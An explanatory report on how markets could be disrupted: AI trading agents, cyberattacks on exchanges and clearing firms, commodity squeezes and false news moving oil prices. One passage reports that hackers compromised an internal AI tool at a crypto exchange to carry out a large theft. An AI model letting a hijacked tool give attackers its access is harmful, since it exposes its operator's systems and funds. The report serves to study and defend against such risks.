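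Saxena and colleagues give a reason to doubt that variety among AI agents would make them safe, though the usual worry is that the agents are all the same. Variety could still hinder an attacker, because the same false signal might cause a crash on one day and have no effect on another. The researchers' experiment had no attacker and no false news, and the agents only made forecasts, so it doesn't show how a mixed market would respond to a hoax.

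In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They are comparing the models with managers that follow fixed rules to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The project plans to produce a prototype and a report. The five aims listed on its poster include ways of influencing the agents' behaviour, but not deliberate deception.

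The Bank of England has described its interest in terms of herding. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on behaviour that could amplify a sell-off, after a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Breeden said in June that the work could also explore whether markets need a kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market when AI models are faulty. The project was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

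Business Quarter also reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's markets. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions, about 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading.

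*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, though the traders have an interest in that being true. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

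For now, a false headline is probably more likely to mislead small investors' agents than a large bank's. Robinhood's approval step gives customers a chance to check the story, but a customer asked to approve a sale because of an accounting scandal may well do so without checking.

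## Could hackers stop a market from working?

Deceiving traders or their AI agents works only if they keep trading, but an attacker who just wants disorder could target the computers that trading depends on. Hackers have already halted a national stock exchange and disabled systems at a supplier of brokers' software and at a bank that settled US government bond trades for other firms. Markets recovered from all three attacks, though one victim needed almost four months to put its books in order.

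### What a market needs besides traders

Suppose a pension fund buys 1,000 shares. Its broker sends the order to the exchange, where a computer called the *matching engine* holds the order book and pairs the order with a seller's. A data feed shows everyone else the new price. The clearing house steps in between the buyer and seller. *Settlement* follows a day or so later, when the shares and money change hands and the official ownership record is updated. Brokers and banks do much of this with software from outside suppliers, and many use the same suppliers.

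Some of these parts have substitutes. More than a dozen American exchanges trade the same shares, so brokers can send their orders elsewhere when one breaks down. Futures trading is harder to move, because a trader who has bought an oil contract on one exchange generally has to sell it there too. Exchanges also tend to keep the matching engine in a single place, because connecting to several sites would cost more and fast traders want their own computers next to the engine, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

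Settlement failures spread from firm to firm. Suppose bank A has sold $10 million of Treasuries to B, B has sold them on to C, and C to D. If hackers lock A's computers on the day of delivery, A can't deliver to B, so B can't deliver to C and C can't deliver to D, making three missed deliveries worth $30 million in total. Clearing houses shorten such chains by cancelling out the trades in the middle, but not every Treasury trade goes through one.

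### Four breakdowns

In August 2020 attackers flooded the network of NZX, New Zealand's stock exchange, with internet traffic. This took down its websites and the platform on which companies publish announcements, and NZX then halted trading, according to its notice in Markets Media's *NZX Suffers Denial Of Service Attack* (2020). An exchange can't fairly keep trading without that platform, even though it looks like a side service, because investors who can't see announcements may be trading against people who have already heard the news.

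Cyberattacks stopped trading on New Zealand's stock exchange, NZX, on four days in 2020. On the second day NZX closed from 11:30 a.m. to 3 p.m., but its main index fell less than 1%, according to Barrett (2020), *Cyberattacks disrupt trading on New Zealand stock exchange twice in 24 hours*. New Zealand's market regulator later found that the exchange had lacked the technology and trained staff to cope, according to RNZ's *FMA slams NZX over cyber attacks, says it was slow to react* (2021). But a review commissioned by NZX concluded that nobody could reasonably have forecast attacks on that scale, RNZ reported.

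On 31 January 2023 hackers seized servers at ION, whose software processes derivatives trades after an exchange has matched them. ION shut off some services to 42 clients, and some of them had to process trades by hand. The attack affected about a fifth of the firms that belong to CME's clearing house, according to *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*, although the hackers had not attacked CME itself. The American regulator, the CFTC, also lacked complete data. It told affected firms to use best estimates in their daily reports on large traders' positions, and it delayed its weekly public summary until the figures were complete.

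The American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) settles Treasury trades for other firms. On 8 November 2023, *ransomware*, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, locked the American arm out of its systems. Fortune (2023) reported that traders sent their deals through other institutions and that a messenger carried settlement data on a USB drive. One trader told Bloomberg (2023) that his failed deliveries had risen by half or doubled, and that there would have been many more if hours had not been extended.

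The next day the US government held one of its worst sales of 30-year bonds in a decade. The dealers who must buy whatever is left over took 24.7% of the bonds, compared with an average of 12% that year. Some investors blamed the hack. But traders quoted in The DESK's *Impact of ICBC hack on trading US Treasuries* (2023) mostly reported limited effects, and one pointed out that ICBC was not a big player in Treasury clearing. If the hack did keep some buyers away, it came closer than the other three breakdowns to raising a government's borrowing costs.

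The breakdown that reached the most markets was an accident. On the evening of 27 November 2025, cooling failed at the data centre near Chicago that houses CME's matching engine, and trading stopped for more than ten hours. Nobody from Tokyo to London could trade CME's futures on gold, oil or interest rates, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* (Chepkova, 2025) describes how brokers who base their own quotes on CME's prices had to use internal models instead. After trading restarted, some professional trading firms stayed out until they were sure the problem was fixed.

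The accident did little lasting harm. S&P 500 futures opened only 0.1% lower that Sunday evening. It happened on the night of Thanksgiving, when few Americans were trading, and a saboteur would surely choose a busier time. But short stoppages are fairly common. CME's clearing house alone had seven in 2025, lasting almost 17 hours in total, and the exchange had two more major outages in January and February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). If stopping a market for a few hours were enough to cause a crisis, one of these outages would probably have caused one.

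An outage is more dangerous when prices are already falling. A fund that can't sell futures to protect itself may sell something else, which spreads the fall to another market. Exchanges sometimes halt trading on purpose in a crash, but then everyone knows the rules and when trading will resume.

### Why false records would be worse than a stoppage

Unlike a theft, an outage leaves everyone owning what they owned before, but they have to wait for service to return. Extortionists usually need the damage to be reversible, because a company has less reason to pay for files it can't get back. The ICBC attack came closer to causing a lasting problem, because the firm could not keep its books and records current until 1 March 2024, according to an SEC order that Tech Monitor described. Legal Dive reported that the SEC imposed no fine because the firm had cooperated and acted promptly to repair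 the damage.

ICBC's records were out of date, but nobody had secretly changed them. If hackers secretly altered a clearing house's records, its members could no longer be sure who owed what once the tampering was discovered. CME handled about 26 million contracts a day in October 2025. If hackers changed 1% of them for five trading days before staff found out, staff would have to find 1.3 million wrong contracts among 130 million, while prices kept moving and the margin due on all of them was in doubt. Firms that don't know whether a trading partner is solvent stop lending to it. A false rumour of tampering could have some of the same effect and would be hard to disprove quickly.

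Nobody is known to have altered the trade records of a large market. It would be difficult because the exchange, the clearing house and both brokers each record every trade. If one broker's books show 5,000 contracts and the clearing house shows 500, staff can check the other copies. An attacker would have to change several copies in the same way, or break into a supplier whose software writes more than one of them. Most criminals have little reason to go to such trouble, but a hostile state might.

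### What has AI changed in 2026?

AI makes hacking cheaper and faster, and it lets less skilled people do more of it. In her June speech, Breeden cited the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the institute had found a "step change" in the ability of AI agents to carry out cyberattacks. *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had jointly warned a month before the speech that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. Developers restrict access to some of the strongest hacking models, but this gives defenders only limited extra time.

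In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That is encouraging for a well-run exchange, but less so for the hundreds of smaller brokers and suppliers connected to it.

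Companies that clean up after cyberattacks are running short of staff. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli security firm Sygnia, told Reuters that his teams had no capacity left when an Asian client reported a breach on 29 October (Satter, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*). If hackers hit several banks in the same week, the banks may have to compete for the same few specialists.

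More attacks also make simultaneous failures disproportionately more likely, which is why Breeden wants the authorities to plan for them. If 20 important firms each have a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given month, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that three or more happen in the same month is about 0.1%. If AI raises each firm's risk to 3%, that chance rises to about 2%, roughly twenty times higher. The risk of simultaneous failures is higher still when firms share software, because a single flaw can bring down all of them.

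The most expensive attack of the autumn was a theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers took $6.34 billion in late October, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. The hackers deceived an engineer with fake job interviews and compromised one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Yonhap's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

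That is a warning for banks and brokers that are giving AI tools access to their systems, because anyone who takes over such a tool may gain the same access. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. The hackers failed far more often than they succeeded, but AI makes it easier to try again.

A theft on this scale would be harder at a stock exchange, which doesn't hold its customers' shares. The institution that records who owns them can also correct a wrong entry. Binance holds its customers' coins itself, and nobody can simply reverse a completed transfer, so it had to ask other platforms to freeze the stolen money. They froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of it.

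### Repairing flaws and recovering quickly

In their joint statement, the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA told firms to be ready to fix software flaws at scale and to consider AI defences that work as fast as AI attackers. Breeden wants energy and telecoms companies to fix theirs quickly too, because markets depend on them. (Attacks on pipelines and power grids can also move commodity prices directly.)

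Hurried repairs also cause breakdowns. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation authority all had outages within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the US government saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. American officials blamed the push to fix vulnerabilities, according to *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026). In December Standard Chartered's online banking in Singapore was still down after almost 22 hours. *Standard Chartered Singapore’s mobile service resumes, but online banking remains unavailable* (Lim, 2026) attributed the outage to cyber security maintenance. Leaving a known flaw open is usually riskier than fixing it quickly, but firms can reduce the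 risk of a breakdown by updating their main and backup systems at different times.

A backup site helps only if the exchange decides to use it. During its 2025 outage, CME had a second site near New York but didn't switch to it because it expected the outage to be short. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that the data centre's owner told clients, including CME, about the emerging problem at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on the day trading stopped. CME announced the halt at 8:41 that evening.

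CME Group (2026) scheduled a practice switch away from its main site for a Saturday in October 2026 and warned that firms connecting only through that site could not take part. Those firms would also be shut out in a real emergency, and if there were enough of them, the market would reopen with few buyers and sellers.

A backup site protects well against fire or overheating but less well against hackers. If it runs the same software as the main site, it has the same flaws, and if it copies the main site's records every second, it also copies any false ones. Breeden therefore asked whether regulators should require key firms to have completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on blank machines ("bare metal"). Rebuilding also requires an older copy of the records that the attacker couldn't reach, and a way to re-enter everything that has happened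 since.

She raised these "enhanced recovery" options as questions, and they are not yet rules. In its July stability report, the Bank urged firms and authorities to reassess whether their "deep cyber recovery capabilities" were good enough, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says that a consultation on technology rules will consider AI-driven attacks and that the Bank is thinking about tests in which many firms fail at once.

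Breeden's other model is Ukraine's Power Banking, which began in 2022, when Russia was bombing the country's power grid. Bank branches with their own backup power stay open during blackouts and also serve other banks' customers. A similar arrangement elsewhere would let one bank take over another's basic services after a cyberattack. It would work best for cash and simple payments. Taking over a clearing house would be much harder, because the replacement would need its members' deposits, positions and legal agreements. ICBC's customers did something similar when they moved their Treasury trades to other firms, but this was possible only because those firms were still working.

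Some of the most useful preparation costs very little. Binance said it lost valuable time during the theft working out how to cancel the hackers' access. A written and rehearsed procedure would have helped. An exchange could also decide in advance to move to its backup site after, say, an hour, even if its engineers expect to fix the main one soon.

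## Are oil, grain, metal and power markets easier to disrupt?

Commodity prices depend on goods being produced, moved and stored, so hackers can disrupt a market by interfering with any of these steps, without attacking an exchange. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, and filling stations in several states ran dry as drivers rushed to stock up. When stocks are low or a route is blocked, small trades and short messages can move commodity prices far more than they move the shares of large companies. When supply is normal, false prices are hard to sustain because the goods keep arriving.

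### What physical goods add

Commodities are harder to store than shares, which an investor can keep for decades at almost no cost. Oil needs tanks, wheat eventually spoils, and power stations have to generate most electricity when people use it. The world therefore keeps only modest inventories of most commodities, and when these run low, buyers who can't wait bid up prices.

Futures contracts tie a commodity's price to the physical goods. A trader who has sold a contract and not bought it back by the time it expires must usually deliver the goods in a specified form and place. Most traders avoid this by buying the contract back first, but they can do so only if someone is willing to sell.

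Supply also often comes from a few producers and travels through narrow routes. Before this year's war with Iran, the Strait of Hormuz carried about a fifth of the oil the world consumed, according to *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026).

Finally, companies that buy and sell commodities often agree to use a *benchmark* instead of negotiating a price. A benchmark is a published price that an exchange may calculate from a few minutes of trading. In 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) took its closing price for nickel from trades between 4:15 and 4:20 p.m. Anyone who moved the price in those five minutes also changed what other firms paid under contracts that used the closing price.

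### Silver in 1980

In a *squeeze*, someone controls the supply that other people need to fulfil their contracts. Suppose sellers have contracted to deliver 100 tonnes of metal to one buyer on Friday. The warehouses hold 60 tonnes, but the buyer already owns 50 of them, so the sellers can get only ten tonnes elsewhere. For the other 90, they have to buy metal from that same buyer or pay to cancel the contracts, at whatever price the buyer asks.

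The best-known attempt was by Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers from a Texas oil family. By the end of 1979 they and a related company controlled about 195 million ounces of silver, roughly half of it through futures. The CFTC accused them and others of buying more than 100 million ounces in little over six months and driving the price artificially high, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hunts Charged With Illegal Silver Trading*. Silver rose from less than $10 an ounce in the summer of 1979 to more than $50 in January 1980.

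The exchanges then changed the rules. On 7 January New York's main metals exchange limited how many silver contracts one trader could hold. Two weeks later it banned new bets, allowing only trades that closed existing positions or protected a business against price changes. Silver fell by about $10 an ounce the next day, and by 27 March it was at $10.80. At that price, the silver the Hunts had held at the end of December was worth $2.1 billion, down from about $6.7 billion.

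The Hunts could not meet their margin calls, so their brokers had to pay the clearing houses for them. One large broker, Bache, was left with about $122 million of unsecured Hunt debts. Thirteen banks then lent a Hunt family company $1.1 billion, which helped keep the brokers and lenders solvent. In 1988 a jury found that the brothers had conspired to corner the market. Bunker Hunt later agreed to a $10 million penalty and a ban on commodity trading, according to the Los Angeles Times article *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989).

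It is hard to profit from squeezing a big market, because the squeezer ends up owning an enormous amount of something at a price that only the squeeze supports. High prices also bring out hidden supply. In 1980, people sold their silver cutlery to be melted down. A saboteur might accept the losses in order to cause lasting harm, such as the brokers' near-failure in March 1980. But the Hunts had been buying conspicuously for months before that happened.

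### Nickel in 2022

The nickel crisis took two days, and no investigation has identified anyone who squeezed the market. Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the price rose. Several firms had sold London Metal Exchange (LME) futures for far more nickel than they could deliver. According to Home's (2023) Reuters column on a review that the exchange commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, four traders had each sold between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes. The LME's warehouses held 80,088 tonnes, and buyers were already waiting to collect more than half of that. The press has identified only one of the four traders, the Chinese steelmaker Tsingshan, which produces huge amounts of nickel but in a form that the LME doesn't accept for delivery.

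As the price rose, these firms lost money and faced margin calls, so they tried to buy their contracts back, which raised the price further. The times below are from the *Final Notice* (2025) in which the FCA, Britain's market regulator, explains why it fined the exchange.

| London time | Price per tonne |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | just under $30,000 |
| 7 March, 1:14 p.m. | $46,850 |
| 7 March, 6:59 p.m. (close) | $50,300 |
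| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 |
| 8 March, 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 |
| 8 March, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 |
| 8 March, 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 |

The LME had automatic limits that rejected orders too far from recent prices. Junior staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market overnight, thought these limits were meant to catch typing errors, so they kept widening them to let genuine trades through. At 4:49 a.m. they switched the limits off. They didn't tell the senior managers in London, and nobody had trained them to. A board member woke at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone.

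The exchange halted nickel trading at 8:15 and cancelled every trade made since midnight. Those trades were worth $12 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. If the exchange had collected margin at a price of $80,000, its members would have owed about $20 billion, and several would probably have gone bust.

Traders who had sold nickel at the high prices lost their profits, and two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued. The High Court ruled in November 2023 that the exchange had acted lawfully and rationally. Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025. Three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to LME's *Judicial review*. In March 2025, the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for controls and training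 that had not prepared it for extreme prices. The fine concerned how the price got so high, so it does not contradict the courts' rulings on the cancellation.

By then it took very little money to move the nickel price. Home reports that on 8 March each purchase of one six-tonne lot raised the price by an average of $250 a tonne. At $80,000 a tonne, buying about $5 million of nickel would have raised the price by roughly 3%. By the earlier estimate, it takes about $29 billion of selling to lower a large share index by roughly 0.3%.

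On 7 March, a financial firm with no significant earlier nickel position bought 12,000 tonnes, which was 13% of that day's net buying. It may simply have been betting that the price would keep rising. The exchange said the review neither confirmed nor ruled out abusive behavior.

A deliberate attacker could have done the same damage with a similar purchase, but only if they knew that other firms were trapped. Even the LME didn't know how badly those firms were trapped, because most of the large positions were in private contracts between firms, and one trader had spread its position over as many as 12 brokers.

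### Oil at less than nothing

A squeeze depends on a shortage of the commodity to be delivered, but an oversupply can also disrupt prices. In April 2020 there was too much oil, and the price of an oil futures contract fell below zero.

Buyers who still hold the main American oil contract when it expires must collect 1,000 barrels per contract at Cushing, a storage hub in Oklahoma. Normally only about 1% of contracts end in delivery, because most buyers sell theirs first. But in 2020 the pandemic had cut demand for fuel, and Cushing was filling up. Its tanks had room for 76 million barrels and already held 58 million, according to *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Oil companies had probably leased much of the remaining space.

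The oil futures contract for May delivery was due to expire on 21 April. At the start of the previous day's session, traders still held 108,593 contracts for about 109 million barrels, according to the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020). Many of them had nowhere to store the oil, and there were few buyers with storage. The price fell from $17.73 a barrel to an official closing price of –$37.63, so a trader who sold one contract at the close paid $37,630 to get rid of it.

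This contract is also a benchmark. The CFTC's staff noted that two oil price indexes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq use to price their exports to the United States went negative on the same day. But the shock was brief and mostly local. Brent, the North Sea benchmark, closed at $19.33 the next day, and the EIA expected few sellers of physical oil to pay buyers to take it.

The CFTC's staff listed many conditions that coincided that day but said they had not tried to identify the root cause. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called their report "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason.

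Other traders sued a London trading firm, Vega Capital, and a group of its traders. The plaintiffs allege that the group arranged to buy large numbers of contracts at the day's official price, whatever it turned out to be, then sold aggressively to push that price down. Someone who sold one contract at $10 a barrel and bought it back at the official price of –$37.63 would have made $47,630. The plaintiffs put the group's profit at up to $500 million, according to the suit as quoted on Leah McGrath Goodman's website.

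In April 2022, a judge found the conspiracy claim against eight of the traders plausible enough to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Traders Who Made $500 Million on Oil Crash Lose Antitrust Ruling* (2022). *Class Certified In Suit Over Oil Market's Historic Price Crash* (Perera, 2025) reported that a judge had allowed the plaintiffs to sue as a class. Neither ruling decided whether the allegation is true. If it is, about a dozen people pushed one of the world's main oil prices below zero, but they could do so only because the market was already close to breaking down.

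### Six words about a tanker

This year's war has been the best test so far of how far information can move a commodity price. The war had enormous physical effects, including Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz after American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. Rubio's *How the US-Iran war took oil prices on a wild ride* gives Brent's price as $72.48 a barrel the day before the strikes and $112.19 on 20 March, a rise of 55% in three weeks. No false story has moved a commodity price that much for that long.

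On 10 March, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, posted on X that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. American crude fell by as much as 19%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. Wright deleted the post, and the White House said there had been no escort. His department blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video.

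Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) reported a price of about $81 at 1:40 p.m., 14% below the previous day's official close. Part of that fall probably came before the post. President Trump had told CBS on Monday that the war was "very complete, pretty much", and oil had fallen by nearly $34 within hours.

Even so, six words had a far larger effect than the 2013 tweet from AP's hacked account, which lowered share prices by 1%. This is probably because so much of the oil price depended on a single uncertain fact. Suppose traders think oil will be worth $70 if the strait reopens soon and $120 if it stays shut. If they think both are equally likely, the price will be around $95. A message that raises their estimate of the chance of reopening to 80% lowers the price to $80, a fall of 16%. Like the most damaging share-market hoaxes, the post also came from a trusted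 source and was hard to check quickly.

On 4 May, Iran's Fars news agency, which is linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed that two missiles had hit an American warship near the strait. Brent rose by more than 5%, to $113.78. The US military denied that Iran had hit any of its ships, and the gain shrank to about 2.5%, according to IBTimes UK's *Oil Prices Spike 5% After Iran Claims Missile Strike on US Vessel*.

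The price of oil went higher that day on true news than it had on the false claim. American forces sank several Iranian boats, and Iranian drones hit a fuel port in the United Arab Emirates. Roytburg (2026), in *'You could say the ceasefire has ceased'*, reports that Brent finished the day nearly 6% up. The false claim was a small part of a day of real fighting, so the episode is a weak example of a denial reversing a price spike.

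Traders also learned to discount what governments told them. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) tracked 269 of Trump's social media posts about Iran or the strait between February and August. The oil price moved by 0.73% on average in the five minutes after a post, compared with 0.2% in a typical five minutes. The 0.73% figure probably overstates the effect of the posts, because when the market was closed, Axios measured the first five minutes after it reopened, which can include a reaction to other overnight news. The effect shrank over time. dpa-AFX's *Crude Oil Plunges Amid Conflicting Reports On Strait Of Hormuz Status* (2026) reported that oil fell sharply on a day in June when Iran's military was declaring the strait shut.

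### Error, propaganda or manipulation?

Manipulation depends on intent, so a price chart can't show whether a false claim was a mistake, propaganda or manipulation. Wright's post seems to have been a mistake. Fars had reasons unrelated to oil for claiming a hit on an American ship, such as impressing Iranians and scaring off other ships. To call either case market manipulation, an investigator would need evidence that the source wanted a false price, and would naturally look for it in trading records from just before the claim. No such evidence is public for either one.

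On 22 October, when Brent was above $112, Trump openly accused Iran of "making up fake hits, mines, and everything else" to raise the oil price before the American midterm elections. He didn't say where the fake attacks had supposedly happened, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accuses Iran of Seeking Higher Oil Prices Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Iran would gain leverage from expensive oil. But Associated Press' *Trump accuses Iran of faking attacks to drive up oil prices* (2026) also mentions a series of attacks on Saudi airports and oil fields, which would have raised the price anyway. Trump also had his own reasons to talk the price down.

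People have used AI to make a lot of fake footage of this war. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes fake drone videos and satellite images that reached millions of people, and says that even official accounts have shared false content. A video posted on 27 March showed a burning tanker in the strait. Malashenko (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Video Shows Oil Tanker Hit In Strait of Hormuz*, found that no credible outlet had reported an attack that day. The tanker's misspelled name resembled that of a container ship hit three weeks earlier.

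Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this footage moved the oil price. EDMO (2026), a European network that monitors disinformation, warned that false content could encourage speculation but gave no figures. Hilotin says false reports have caused short-term swings in oil prices but names none, and much of the article describes a company's tool for detecting fakes. Someone could study the question fairly easily by taking a few hundred debunked videos with known posting times and comparing prices before and after, as Axios did with Trump's posts. The two false claims known to have moved oil prices this year were a short post by a cabinet secretary and a news agency report, and neither needed AI.

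### The data behind the price

An attacker could also tamper with the information that traders use to check claims. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and companies sell this data to traders, but the system doesn't verify what a ship transmits. Crews can switch off their transponders or send a false position. In early March, about 1.6 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through Hormuz, around 8% of the usual flow. Roytburg reports that most of it was on ships with their transponders off, so the tracking data missed these shipments at a time when traders needed it.

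A firm that buys satellite photographs directly from the satellite's operator is harder to fool with a fake. A fake posted on social media could still fool other traders, at least until the firms with their own photographs have checked those.

Crop prices depend heavily on government statistics. In August 2019, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that farmers had planted more corn than traders expected, and corn futures fell 25 cents a bushel, or about 6%, the most the exchange allowed in a day. Staff finish these reports in a locked area without phones or internet access, a precaution that goes back to 1905, when a government statistician leaked cotton figures to speculators. Someone who stole the numbers early could profit from them without anyone noticing. Altering them would cause a larger shock, but the department could publish the correct figures within hours.

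### Electricity

Electricity prices can jump without any false information. Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts. Power stations offer 990 megawatts at $40 a megawatt-hour, and the next cheapest offer is $200. In most wholesale markets, the most expensive power station needed sets the price for all of them, so all the city's power costs $200 a megawatt-hour. If the city used 1% less, the price would be $40.

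Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied whether hackers could manipulate electricity prices by taking over large numbers of internet-connected appliances that use a lot of power, such as air conditioners. They simulated this with data from American power markets and concluded that small changes in demand could move prices enough to benefit a chosen trader or impose heavy costs on everyone else. Nobody is known to have tried such an attack. Traders have used a simpler method. In January 2001, during California's power crisis, an Enron trader persuaded a plant in Nevada to invent a reason to shut down, in a phone call that is public only because Enron recorded it.

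AI would mainly make the hacking easier here, as it does against banks and brokers. The grid's operator can see changes in demand or generation within seconds, but proving that someone caused them on purpose may take months.

### Reserves, limits and counting the barrels

Many governments store oil for emergencies. On 11 March, the International Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich oil-importing countries, agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most in its history. Roytburg calculated that this would last only about 20 days if it had to replace the roughly 20 million barrels a day that normally passed through Hormuz. Reserves can cover almost all of the loss from a broken pipeline or a damaged refinery, but they can only delay a shortage if a major strait closes. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) models the rapid draining of stocks after this release as a worst case for the oil market.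 Reserves don't help against a ten-minute hoax, and no reserve of this kind protects nickel or electricity.

*Position limits* cap how many contracts one trader may hold. They make a squeeze harder because it needs a huge position, and the limits imposed in January 1980 helped to end the Hunts' attempt. But an exchange can only enforce limits on positions it can see, and a limit that is reasonable for copper may be far too high for a smaller market such as nickel. Oliver Wyman told the LME to base its limits on the size of each market and to monitor risks outside the exchange, according to Recycling Today's *LME nickel report finds outsized positions involved*.

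Physical goods are also hard to hide for long. People can count the tankers, and refineries know whether their oil has arrived. This is the main reason a false story about oil supply should fade within days at most, unlike one about a company's accounts. The energy analyst Ben Cahill told Axios that many of Trump's claims about Hormuz had "zero correlation" with the number of barrels leaving the strait, and that traders had therefore stopped reacting to them.

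Nobody could count the nickel contracts in 2022. The LME now requires weekly reports of positions held outside the exchange, and according to Clifford Chance (2025) it also stops prices from moving more than 15% in a day. The four big sellers had their positions before Russia invaded Ukraine, so weekly reports would have given the exchange several weeks to notice that they had promised far more nickel than its warehouses held. Weekly reports would still be too slow to follow a price that triples in three trading days.

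## Who would attack a market, and has anyone done so?

Governments attacked each other's money long before AI existed, though they seldom did it by trading.

### Banknotes, sterling and mortgage bonds

Early in the Second World War, German officials planned to scatter forged banknotes over Britain so that people would stop trusting the pound. The SS later forced about 140 Jewish prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to make the notes. The forgeries had a total face value of more than £100 million and fooled many banks, but Germany never dropped them. The SS instead spent them abroad on spies and supplies, which worked only while people trusted the pound. Even so, the Bank of England stopped issuing notes larger than £5 in 1943.

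The United States put pressure on the pound much more successfully in 1956, after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. Nervous traders were already selling pounds, so the United States didn't need to sell any itself. Britain had promised to hold the pound at about $2.80, so it had to buy those pounds with its dollar reserves, which fell by $279 million in November alone. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the United States would not support one until British troops left. Britain announced its withdrawal in early December, and within days the IMF agreed to provide $1.3 billion.

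Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary in 2008, later wrote that Russia had made a "top-level approach" to China that year about the bonds of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government had created to support mortgage lending. In his account, Russia proposed that the two countries sell large amounts of these bonds together, forcing Washington to use its emergency powers to prop up the companies. Paulson said China refused, and the Kremlin denied making the proposal, according to Raw Story (2010).

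Both countries sold anyway. Steil and Walker calculate in *The Dangers of Debt* that Russia sold $170 billion during 2008 and China sold nearly $50 billion between June and December. Investors demanded a much higher return on the bonds than on Treasuries. American firms that had used the bonds as security for short-term loans had to provide more, which worsened the credit crunch. The government took control of both companies in September.

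Steil and Walker conclude that Paulson was right to worry, and sales of this size can clearly hurt. But the evidence doesn't show that either government sold in order to cause harm. Both companies were losing billions on bad mortgages, and a cautious investor with no hostile plan would have sold too. The Russian figure also covers the whole year, including the months after the takeover. Paulson's story is second-hand, since he was not party to any talks between Moscow and Beijing.

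### Who has a reason to attack?

A large state usually owns a lot of what it would be attacking. A government that held $700 billion of another country's bonds and sold enough to push the price down 5% could lose up to $35 billion, and the other country's central bank might buy everything it sold. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks. China also depends on selling goods to Americans, and Paulson thought China had little incentive to disengage quickly from the American financial system, according to The Washington Times (2010).

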